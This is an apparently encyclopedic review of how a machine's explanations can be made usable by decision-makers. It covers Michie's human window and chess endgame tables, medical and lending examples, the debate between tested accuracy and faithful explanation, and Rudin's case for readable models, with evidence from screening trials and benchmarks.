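# Machine-to-human intelligibility: what makes a machine's explanation usable by the person who must decide

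## Why an accurate answer may still be unusable

Machine-to-human intelligibility means that a particular person can understand and use a message that a machine produces. It matters wherever someone must act on a computer's output, such as a doctor given a suggested diagnosis or a loan officer given a recommended refusal. That person is the decision-maker, and the patient or loan applicant whom the decision is about is the decision subject. An explanation is whatever the machine offers in support of an answer beyond the answer itself. Accuracy is how often the machine's answers are right over a set of cases, and a machine may be perfectly accurate and still baffle everyone who deals with it. Researchers in artificial intelligence have had a clear example since 1977.

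### Thompson's table and the two supervisors

That year Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories brought a program to a computing congress in Toronto. It played one chess ending, king and queen against king and rook, without error. Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, describes how Thompson made it. The computer generated every legal position with those four pieces and marked each checkmate with a zero. It then worked backwards, giving a one to each position from which one move gives mate, a two to each position in which every legal move leads to a one, and so on. The highest mark was 61, counting each player's moves separately, so the longest win takes 31 moves. To play, the program only had to look up the position on the board.

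The ending of queen against rook is a win for the queen from nearly every starting position, and chess masters could ordinarily count on winning it against any human opponent. At Toronto, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, played the queen's side against Thompson's table and could not win, however often they tried. *From Chinese Room to Human Window* (van Emden and Vellino) quotes the report that Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, wrote a few months later. The masters wanted to know what ideas lay behind the defence, which included such bizarre moves as separating the king from its rook. Neither the program nor Thompson could tell them. The table had about 4 million entries, but none was an idea a chess player could use, such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board.

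Friedel, writing four decades later, places the table in the early 1980s and gives it 1.9 million positions. Michie's report is the better guide to the year, since it dates from October 1977. The two counts would roughly agree if Michie counted each arrangement twice, once for each player to move. Friedel recalls that Walter Browne, a grandmaster who won the United States championship several times, also failed against the table, as did Karpov and Kasparov in a hurried attempt in a press room. Peter Leko, then fourteen, failed one evening, but he worked out a method in bed that night and won flawlessly the next morning. A very talented human could therefore hold a winning strategy in mind, but the table was no help in finding it.

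Michie worried about what would happen when more was at stake than a chess game. He illustrated this with a thought experiment in *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984). *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) reprints the passage. Two supervisors watch over an automated system in a factory, a transport network or a defence installation, and must take over by hand if it malfunctions. One day the system does the industrial equivalent of separating its king and rook in chess. The supervisors cannot tell whether this is a malfunction or a good action that merely looks strange. They ask the system to explain, but it keeps giving the same answer. They may undo a superior control decision by overriding the system, or allow an accident by leaving it alone.

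In the 1970s the steel company Hoogovens gave a computer control of a rolling mill, in which hot slabs pass through a series of rollers at carefully matched speeds, and kept the human operators as supervisors who could override it. According to van Emden and Vellino, the operators could not make sense of the line's behaviour. They were tempted to intervene when the controller was running as accurately as its designers intended, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they should have. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, reports that productivity fell below that of plants with traditional controls. An inquiry then recommended displays that would help operators predict the mill's performance and understand the automation's decisions. The usual display showed only the state of the process. Both accounts rely on one 1977 magazine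 article, and output can fall for several reasons, so the case is best treated as an illustration.

The supervisors may know that the system is accurate without knowing when it is wrong. Suppose it has been right in 990 of the last 1,000 cases. They can expect about ten errors in the next thousand, but they cannot tell from that figure whether the case in front of them is one of the ten, let alone what to do if it is. This does not matter to someone who will follow the machine whatever happens, but telling its failures from its successes is most of the job for someone who must step in when it fails.

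A model's accuracy also depends on the cases used to measure it. *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* (Wortman Vaughan and Wallach) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk. One of the models contained a rule that asthma lowered a patient's risk. This was true in the records because doctors sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where excellent treatment gave them good outcomes. A hospital that followed the rule and sent such patients home would have withheld the treatment that made the rule true. Testing the model on more records of the same kind would have confirmed the rule, and the researchers caught the problem only because the model was simple enough to read.

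### The human window

Nobody could read Thompson's table, though every entry in it was plain. Michie explained this by what he called the human window, in *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (1982). *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a limit on comprehension that comes from how much the human brain can compute and store. Van Emden and Vellino give the clearest account of how it applies to chess, which depends on the fact that one can play the same ending perfectly in very different ways.

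At one extreme is a program that contains only the rules of chess and searches every line of play to the end. A person can easily understand this program and check that it is correct, but can't carry it out, because short-term memory fails after a few moves and countermoves. At the other extreme is the table. If it were printed like a telephone directory, anyone could look up a position and play the move beside it, but the move alone doesn't show how it helps to win. Programs between these extremes trade some memory for some calculation. One kind groups positions by features that a player would recognise and attaches a move to each group. Another splits the ending into stages, each with its own goal, and searches only as far as the next goal. The human window is the part of this range where a person can both understand the procedure and carry it out. Michie thought that the task of machine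 intelligence was to find out whether a given problem has such a window and, if so, to build the program inside it.

Shapiro, who worked with Michie at Edinburgh, called a procedure "brain-compatible" if a person can understand it and can check it by applying it mentally to any given example. He remarked that some computer programs of the day could not be understood, and almost none could be checked this way.

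Rules and decision trees do not automatically fall inside the window, even though they consist of readable tests. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes a decision tree that Ross Quinlan's learning program ID3 produced for another chess problem, recognising when a knight is lost within three turns, counting each player's moves separately. The program took 34 seconds to build the tree from 715 examples. The tree was accurate and ran five times faster than the best search program that Quinlan could write by hand. But it had 177 nodes, and a chess master found it "completely opaque" and could not make sense of even parts of it. Other machine-made rules have been intelligible to experts. In a project on soybean diseases, rules that a computer derived from 307 cases correctly diagnosed all but one of 376 new plants, while rules elicited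 from a plant pathologist, Barry Jacobsen, got 83 per cent right. Jacobsen improved his own rules to 93 per cent, then gave them up and adopted the machine's as his reference material, which he could do because they were in a form that he could read and use.

Michie did not want every program to be like this. He wrote that people can tolerate a black box, a system whose workings they cannot follow, in some applications, but not in the control software of nuclear power stations or the American missile-warning system. In the passage that Srinivasan and colleagues reprint, he asked that the decisions of socially important systems be "not only scrutable but refutable". A decision is scrutable if people can examine the grounds for it. Refuting it requires more, because a person must reach a reasoned judgement that the machine's explanation is incorrect or incomplete. The supervisors could have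 done this only if the system had given them an explanation definite enough to be wrong.

In 1988 Michie turned these demands into three grades of machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs improve with data. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues describe the grades in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A weak learner makes better predictions as it receives more data, and its predictions may be highly accurate. A strong learner must also express what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong learner must also teach what it has learned to a person, who then performs better than someone who studied only the data. Later researchers have run trials to measure the explanatory effect, which is the average difference in performance between people taught with the machine's explanation and people given only the examples.

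The middle grade, strong, is unclear because its definition varies. Quinlan's opaque tree would qualify as strong under the wording of Muggleton and colleagues, since a tree of tests is symbolic. Baskar and colleagues say that a strong learner must communicate in a form that humans can comprehend, and the tree does not meet that requirement. Michie assumed that such a form would be symbolic, but the chess master's blackout suggests that a symbolic form is not always comprehensible. Comprehensibility was harder to measure than accuracy, so definitions of machine learning in the 1990s, as Muggleton and colleagues observe, tended to keep accuracy and drop comprehensibility.

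### Intelligible to whom

The human window implies that a program or an explanation can be intelligible only to a particular receiver. Baskar and colleagues read Michie as describing a relation between a sender, a message and a receiver. If the receiver changes, the relation may fail even though the message stays the same.

An X-ray tool that Srinivasan and colleagues discuss reported for one image that the patient did not have Covid, because the probability of air-space opacification (clouding in the lungs) was low, that of cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) was high, and those of three other conditions were low. A senior radiologist replied that the explanation left out an opacification in the right upper lobe that was consistent with Covid. The explanation was clear enough for the radiologist to find fault with, but a patient who received it could hardly have said what was missing. Even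 radiologists may differ in which explanations they can fault. When the researchers repeated the exercise with a second radiologist, that radiologist refuted different ones.

People also want explanations for different purposes. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, consider three answers to why a certain car is red: it reflects light of a certain wavelength, someone painted it, and the dealer had no other colour in stock. All three may be true, but the first suits a physics lesson and the last suits a friend who knows that the owner dislikes red. Similarly, "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" may be a reason why a bank refused a loan, but it explains nothing to the applicant. They argue that a reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question and enables the hearer to act in a more informed way. They add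 that it need only be approximately true, which many writers on high-stakes decisions would not accept.

The phrase "machine-to-human intelligibility" comes from Srinivasan and colleagues, who use it for one half of a two-way exchange. The other half, human-to-machine intelligibility, is about whether the machine can use what a person tells it. They propose axioms for inferring each half from what the human and the machine do. They criticise "one-way explainability", in which a machine issues an explanation without regard to who will read it or what should follow if the reader objects. They compare it to a car that displays its speed as 212,085 furlongs per fortnight and then does nothing when the driver brakes. That reading, equal to about 127 kilometres an hour, could be accurate, but no driver could use it.

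"Explainability" and "interpretability" have no agreed definitions, as Wortman Vaughan and Wallach point out, and researchers often use them interchangeably with "intelligibility". Wortman Vaughan and Wallach use "intelligibility" to mean that the people with a stake in a system can understand and monitor its behaviour as far as their goals require. They prefer this word because it keeps the focus on those particular people. The European Commission's expert group on artificial intelligence calls the same thing "explainability".

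### Kinds of explanation and ways of relying on them

Suppose a bank's system recommends refusing a loan. It might support the recommendation with a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to the answer. The scores might show that income counted heavily against the applicant, existing debt counted against them somewhat less, and length of employment counted slightly in their favour. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach describe two popular ways to compute such scores. LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's behaviour on inputs similar to the applicant's. SHAP uses a rule from cooperative game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs.

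A counterfactual explanation instead describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the answer, for example that the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's yearly income had been 4,000 euros higher. Applicants may well prefer this because it shows them what they could do about the refusal. It is less useful to a data scientist looking for a fault in the model.

If the bank uses a language model, the explanation may be a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning the model writes before or with its answer. It might cover the applicant's income and two job changes within a year, then end with the conclusion that the risk is too high.

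Any of these explanations can mislead. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the machine's answer. If the applicant's postcode changed the outcome but the chain of thought never mentions it, the explanation is unfaithful. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation convinces the person who reads it. The same explanation could be very plausible, because low income and frequent changes of job are what a loan officer expects to hear about. The danger is greatest when a separate procedure constructs the explanation afterwards. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach warn that such explanations may not reflect the model's true behaviour, and some methods give quite different explanations for similar cases with similar predictions.

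Overreliance means following the machine when it is wrong, as when a loan officer is convinced by the unfaithful explanation and turns away an applicant who would have repaid. The opposite mistake is overriding the machine when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both mistakes. The steel mill's operators avoided neither, since they wanted to interfere at the wrong moments and later held back when they should have stepped in.

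Writers disagree about what would have helped them, or Michie's two supervisors. Some think they need no explanation if the machine has proved accurate in sufficiently demanding tests. Others insist on a true account of the computation that led to the answer, however convincing a substitute may be. Srinivasan and colleagues look for a successful exchange, in which the person confirms or refutes what the machine has offered and gives reasons. Michie's ultra-strong grade suggests that the person should learn something and become better at the task. Decision theorists would judge an explanation by how much it could improve, or actually improves, the expected quality of decisions. A more modest demand is that the explanation should let the decision-maker check whether this particular answer is right. Some writers focus instead on the decision subject, who needs an explanation to contest what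 the machine and its user have decided.

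## The view that tested accuracy is enough

The case for relying on test results alone comes mostly from medicine, where doctors have long used treatments that nobody could explain.

### The comparison with drugs

The philosopher Alex John London set out the argument in 2019. People expect experts to give reasons for their advice, and in some fields experts can. A structural engineer knows what loads a bridge must carry and how its materials behave, so the engineer can explain why the design will stand. Medicine has much less knowledge of this kind. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still unsure why it works. They prescribed both drugs because experience had shown that they helped.

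Plausible explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more breast tissue made the cancer less likely to return, until a series of trials showed they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and retinol to try to prevent it. The investigators stopped the trial early because more people taking the supplements were developing lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group. London concludes that where causal knowledge is this patchy, careful tests of whether something works deserve more confidence than a theory of why it should. The same goes for diagnostic programs, and London calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". If the more accurate of two programs is the one nobody can understand, a hospital that picks the other will miss disease it could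 have found.

A doctor's own judgement is not much easier to inspect than a program's. Patients in a clinic are often older or sicker than those in the trials, and doctors adjust treatments for them by weighing associations they could not fully explain. Developers can at least measure a program's accuracy and improve it.

The pneumonia model that rated asthmatic patients as low-risk looks like a counterexample. London replies that such a model correctly predicts who dies under usual hospital care, which is all its records could show. The error is using it to predict who would die without that care. London therefore argues that regulators should approve each system for a specific decision after it has been tested on that decision, as they approve drugs for specific conditions. This diagnosis is fair, but someone still has to notice that the two predictions differ, and the researchers on the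 pneumonia project noticed by reading a rule.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, object to the comparison with drugs, which are only one of medicine's tools. Hospitals let only specialists operate radiography machines, because the operator must know something of how the machine works to control its failures. Cinà and colleagues also deny that one must choose between testing a system and explaining it. An explanation might even make a trial unnecessary by leading developers to discard a clinically implausible model beforehand. This last point is compatible with London's argument, which is against giving up accuracy to get an explanation. The argument gives no reason to prefer an opaque model when a readable one is equally accurate, as Cinà and colleagues say of one that predicts strokes.

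### Reliability in place of transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ask what could justify a doctor in believing the output of a program that no human can follow. A common proposal is to add a second program that shows how the first works. Suppose an opaque program classifies skin lesions, and the second program lists the mole's size, shape and colour as the basis for the classification. The doctor now needs a reason to believe this explanation, which may have left out a variable that mattered. A third program could check the second, but the doctor would then need a reason to believe the third.

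Their alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor may believe a result because a reliable process produced it, whether or not the doctor can follow the process. Its formal statement compares two probabilities. The next results of a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than the next results of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far. The doctor therefore needs evidence that a good record was not luck, and Durán and Jongsma list four sources of it:

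- verification and validation, which compare the outputs with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of how someone built it;
- the history of successful and failed implementations;
- the judgement of experts.

A doctor who has test evidence that a program calculates chemotherapy doses accurately may trust the dose without an account of the calculation. *Response to our reviewers* (2021) accepts a further indicator suggested by a critic, a measure of the uncertainty in the program's outputs.

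The regress argument works only against an explanation program that nobody has checked. Developers can test such a program, for instance by altering the inputs it names and seeing whether the model's answer changes. If the program passes, reliabilists have reason, by their own standard, to trust it. The argument also doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read directly. Durán and Jongsma partly concede the point. Their main claim is that trust does not require transparency, but late in the article they count transparency among the indicators of reliability and even call it necessary.

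They also hold that a program's reliability may justify a doctor in believing its prediction but does not settle what the doctor should do. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups put safety first, and the prediction's accuracy does not determine which of them is right.

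### False reassurance about the single case

According to Cinà and colleagues, the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors made a different argument in 2021, against the explanations currently available. They argued that these can be useful for studying a model in general but not for judging an individual case. The user often cannot tell whether the explanation of a case makes sense, and relies on unsupported intuition instead.

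Heat maps colour the parts of an image that counted most towards the machine's answer. If a map highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but the machine may have responded to something else in the same patch of pixels. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports that seven heat-map methods did worse than human experts on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from X-rays.

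Boris Babic, I. Glenn Cohen and colleagues made a related point in *Science*. According to HealthExec's summary, *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, such explanations only approximate the black box that still produces the decisions, so a doctor can understand an explanation well and still be mistaken about the machine.

Cinà and colleagues accept the danger but think it mostly concerns images. A doctor can interpret a patient's glucose level but not a single pixel. If an explanation singles out glucose and body mass index, the doctor can consider whether it makes sense for the prediction to depend on them. This exception is substantial because much of medicine and nearly all lending use records made up of values that people can interpret.

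In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi argued that doctors still need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, perhaps because of the population its training data came from. Explanations would then be a tool for auditors looking for flaws and biases in the system as a whole.

### The evidence at its best

The MASAI mammography trial is among the strongest evidence for this view. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara first assessed each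 mammogram, then sent low-risk and intermediate-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). About 90 per cent of the mammograms in this group went to one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

The main question was whether removing a reader would cause screening to miss more cancers that then surfaced between rounds. The researchers would accept the new method only if they could rule out an increase of 20 per cent or more. They counted 82 such cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per thousand women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the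 result as a 12 per cent reduction, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

Screening found 80.5 per cent of the cancers in the AI group (338 of 420) and 73.8 per cent in the control group (262 of 355), a statistically significant difference. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women who did not have cancer. An earlier analysis of the trial found that using AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent.

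The two groups were almost the same size, yet the AI group had 65 more cancers in total. Unless this was due to chance, the new method probably found some cancers that would otherwise have appeared later, or that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial also did not test accuracy entirely without explanation. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography* describes how Transpara gives each examination a score from 1 to 10 and marks suspicious areas on the image. The marks are a limited explanation, and at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Gommers and colleagues tested the scores, marks and radiologists together. Their results are good evidence that a hospital can adopt this arrangement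 without knowing how the program arrives at its scores, but they do not show how the radiologists would have done without the marks.

Srinivasan and colleagues want machines to explain their outputs, but they accept that a tool called ARDA may not need to. ARDA examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage from diabetes that can lead to blindness. Over 100 clinicians labelled its training images, and it has been through a clinical trial. It is meant to help with triage in places where one clinician examines thousands of patients a day.

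Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked ARDA's accuracy after it had screened more than 600,000 patients. Ophthalmologists in the United States regraded the photographs of a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. Among the 3,941 patients with usable photographs, ARDA detected 97.0 per cent of severe cases and correctly ruled out severe disease in 96.4 per cent of the rest. It graded the few severe cases it missed as moderate, a grade that still led to referral.

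### What the view requires

This view fits breast and eye screening unusually well. The new patients resemble those in the tests, and experts can establish the right answer with a biopsy or a second look at the photograph. An error rate can be calculated from thousands of cases, and someone can keep checking the system after deployment. If any of these conditions is missing, a good test result is weaker evidence that the next answer will be right. For example, if the system overseen by Michie's two supervisors guarded a defence installation, they could hardly have collected a thousand real attacks to test it on.

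London sets strict requirements for developers. They should find the limits beyond which a system is no longer accurate and test the system on several sets of data. They should then run prospective trials that compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients, and audit it once it is in use.

The trials also have to include the people who will use the machine. In one trial that Sánchez reviews, the language model GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent on open-ended diagnostic problems. Doctors who could consult it scored 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for doctors who could not. A hospital that relied on the model's own score would have far overestimated how much it would help doctors.

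### When conditions change

A model may be used with patients or equipment unlike those in its tests. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System Developed on Mydriatic Retinal Images* reports on a different eye-screening program, developed on images taken with dilated pupils. Field workers in India then went from house to house and photographed 11,199 people with handheld cameras, without dilating their pupils. The program's sensitivity on these photographs was about 72 per cent. Sánchez describes a sepsis model, already in use in hospitals, that scored only 0.63 when outsiders tested it. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

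Defenders reply that further testing revealed these failures, and that the remedy is to test in each new setting and keep testing. The Indian study of ARDA shows how to do this well, and Brant and colleagues recommend that everyone who deploys such a program monitor it and publish the results. This is a good answer where experts can re-grade a sample within weeks, but a weaker one where the correct answer becomes known late or never. The Swedish researchers needed two years of follow-up to count the cancers that screening had missed, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Monitoring also detects a change only after the machine has made some mistakes, and an explanation might have exposed the problem earlier.

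### From the average to the case at hand

Critics object that an error rate does not show which answers are wrong. Defenders can reply, in part, that a well-tested system can supply much more than a single average. Brant and colleagues found that ARDA was right only 50.7 per cent of the time when it reported severe disease, but 99.9 per cent of the time when it reported none. A clinic can use these two figures to set a policy in which an ophthalmologist examines everyone the program flags, so nobody needs to guess which flags are false. Uncertainty estimates can divide the cases more finely. Defenders can also cite Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that current explanations do not show whether an individual answer is right either.

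Relying on tested accuracy works when one policy suits every case with the same output. It works less well when the institution expects a person to overrule the machine occasionally, because that person needs a reason to treat one case differently from others with the same score. Durán and Jongsma expect this of doctors, writing in their reply to critics that physicians must at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and understand the quality of the input data. A doctor may be able to do that using medical knowledge and the patient's notes, without an explanation from the machine, but not using the machine's tested accuracy alone.

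### Owing someone a reason

Some decisions need to be justified to the person they affect. Durán and Jongsma answer that a doctor should be able to explain what the possible treatments would mean for the patient, which does not require explaining the algorithm. Doctors already take responsibility for MRI scanners whose workings they could not fully describe. If a program threatens the patient's freedom to choose, it does so by offering only one treatment, and it should instead offer a ranked list with the risks of each. London adds that published evidence of a system's accuracy at a defined task itself protects people from being treated arbitrarily.

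Babic and Cohen (2024), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, challenge the growing consensus that AI systems must be explainable. They argue that a moral requirement for explainability, and especially a legal one, should meet standards that current methods often fail to meet and perhaps cannot. By contrast, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can help clinicians justify their decisions.

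The argument from accuracy is most convincing when the person affected by the decision wants what the tests measured. A patient and a hospital, for example, both want a correct diagnosis. A rejected loan applicant has less reason to care that the bank's model predicts defaults well on average. The applicant may want to know whether the bank used the wrong figure for their income or counted their postcode against them, and they can't learn either from the model's error rate. The law may also entitle them to reasons.

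## The view that an explanation must describe what the machine actually did

A rejected loan applicant who asks whether the bank's model counted their postcode is asking what the model did. If the postcode made the difference, an account of the risks of lending to people on low incomes does not answer the question, however sensible it sounds. Some researchers hold that an explanation of any high-stakes decision must be faithful to what the model did, and that a merely plausible one may do more harm than none.

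### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known case for this view in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She objects to the common practice of training an opaque model, building a simpler model that imitates it, and presenting the imitation as an explanation. Such an explanation must be wrong on some inputs, because if it matched the opaque model on every input, developers could discard the opaque model and use the explanation alone.

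Rudin concludes that if the two models agree in 90 per cent of cases, a tenth of the explanations are incorrect, so users cannot trust the explanations and should not trust the opaque model either. This is a little hasty, because a bank can run both models on each application and withhold the explanation whenever their answers differ. The bank cannot as easily detect cases where both models give the same answer for different reasons.

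Rudin's example is a program that predicts, from age and criminal history, whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. The program does not use race, but age and criminal history are correlated with race in the records, so another model could imitate the program fairly well with a rule that predicts arrest because a prisoner is black. A judge who read this rule would wrongly conclude that the program uses race. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS's scores, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

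The claim that explanations must be wrong applies only to those that stand in for the whole model. A narrower explanation, such as a counterfactual for one refused loan, can be true. Rudin's complaint about narrower explanations is that they leave out too much. For example, two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog look nearly identical, although one marks the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. The maps show where the evidence is in the photograph but not how the network used it.

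Rudin proposes using models that people can read. A readable model is faithful by construction because the reader sees the rules or sums that produce the answer. Rudin suggests that the law could forbid a black box for certain decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are at the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) proposes a stricter version of the ban, in which the deployer must prove that no readable model of similar accuracy exists. It predicts that hardly anyone could then use a black box for such decisions.

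### How a readable model works

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, explains why researchers on the pneumonia project that found the asthma rule declined to use their most accurate model, a neural network, on patients. On one dataset it had scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. As with the sepsis model, guessing would score 0.5. The researchers knew how to repair what the network had learned about asthma, for example by retraining it without that feature, but they worried about patterns they had not found. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home. So the researchers chose logistic regression, in which they could see the weight on asthma and change it.

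Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the project's records of 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model. Such a model learns a separate curve for each feature, reads off the patient's value on each curve, and adds the values up:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and b is a baseline. If x₁ is the patient's age, f₁ is the curve for age. The left-hand side, the logarithm of the odds, is the patient's risk score. The curves can take any shape, whereas logistic regression allows only straight lines. Each curve involves only one feature, so a doctor can inspect it without thinking about the others. An extended version, GA2M, adds terms for a few pairs of features, such as age and cancer.

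For an 86-year-old with a temperature above 41.5°C, the model starts from a baseline of −2.2 in log-odds, which corresponds to a death rate of about 10 per cent. Age adds 0.35 and the fever about 1. If every other feature adds nothing, the total is −0.85, a 30 per cent chance of death. If the patient also has asthma and the model subtracts 0.3 for it, the predicted chance falls to 24 per cent. A doctor who looks at the terms can see that the asthma term lowered the prediction, recognise the effect of intensive care, and set the term to zero. This returns the prediction to 30 per cent without changing the other curves. The true effect of asthma is not zero, but it cannot be estimated from these records. An expert could instead redraw the curve so that asthma raises the risk, but would have to decide by how much.

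The other curves revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps for the same reason as asthma. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The data contained no patients in that range, apparently because the records gave every normal heart rate as zero.

A model of this form can still be too complex for its readers to understand. Caruana and colleagues built another, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each patient, they showed only the six terms that raised the risk most, and acknowledged that these were not a complete explanation. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, says the pairwise terms in current models are often so irregular that practitioners cannot interpret them or check them against what they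 know, and proposes restricting each one to a simple shape. Quinlan's chess tree was similarly hard to interpret. Faithfulness guarantees only that the reader sees what the model computed, and in some experiments even readable models failed to help people catch errors.

### Whether readability costs accuracy

*Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* (Zhou and Danks, 2020) presents, and then criticises, a simple argument that requiring a model to be readable reduces its performance. Readable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best readable model can at most equal the best model overall. The subset is usually small, so we should expect the best readable model to perform worse.

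This shows that a readable model can't outperform the best model overall, but not that it must do worse. Rudin replies that many different models usually fit a limited amount of data about equally well. The larger and more varied this collection (the "Rashomon set") is, the more likely it is to contain a readable model. As evidence, Rudin points out that very different methods often score about the same on the same data. The argument makes a good readable model likely but not certain, and finding one can be computationally hard.

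For tables with meaningful columns, such as medical or credit records, a good deal of evidence supports Rudin. On the pneumonia data, GA2M scored 0.858, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.849 for boosted trees, two opaque methods that combine many decision trees. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that GA2M was also as accurate as the best neural networks from the original project. On hospital readmission, the scores for GA2M and boosted trees differed only in the fourth decimal place.

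COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that a list of three rules predicted arrests about equally well on records from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. They predict no arrest for everyone else. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it. According to Rudin, readable models did just as well as black boxes, and one of them won a prize.

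Patrick Zschech and colleagues compared five kinds of additive model with six traditional methods and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability, according to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Largely the same group returned to the question in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024). In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) call that study strong evidence against the trade-off. Their own study compared sixteen readable methods, and no opaque ones, on 216 datasets. No readable method was consistently best at classification tasks, such as predicting who will default. A bank that tries only one may therefore blame readability for poor results that came from its choice of method.

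Other comparisons favour opaque models. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured an average score of 0.917 for four kinds of opaque model and 0.900 for an additive model without pairwise terms. Neural networks and boosted trees took the top fourteen places in *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for predictions from tables. *TabAbax* (2026) reports a later ranking of 99 methods on 51 datasets, in which a newer model, Kumo-Tabular, had an average rank of about six. Such rankings show which method wins more often but not how many more patients or borrowers it would classify correctly. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network with readable features, intended to be both intelligible and accurate. It matched opaque models on some datasets and scored slightly lower on another.

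On this evidence, readable models lose little accuracy on tabular data, and sometimes none. Rudin thinks comparisons on a fixed dataset exaggerate the loss, because people who can read a model can also improve the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results exposed errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

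Readable models are harder to build for images and text. Rudin describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of its picture with learned examples, such as a typical blue jay's head. These networks are about as accurate as the opaque ones they came from. Nobody has a readable substitute for a large language model, so anyone who relies on such a model needs an explanation of an opaque system and a way to know whether that explanation is faithful.

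### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

One test is to change the inputs that the explanation names. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 40 per cent risk of default, and a feature attribution credits 15 points of this to income and 1 point to postcode. If a tester replaces the applicant's income with the average income, the predicted risk should drop to about 25 per cent. If it drops only to 38 per cent, while replacing the postcode lowers it to 22 per cent, the attribution has misdescribed the model. However, a substitution can create an applicant unlike any in the training data, and the model may behave oddly for such an applicant.

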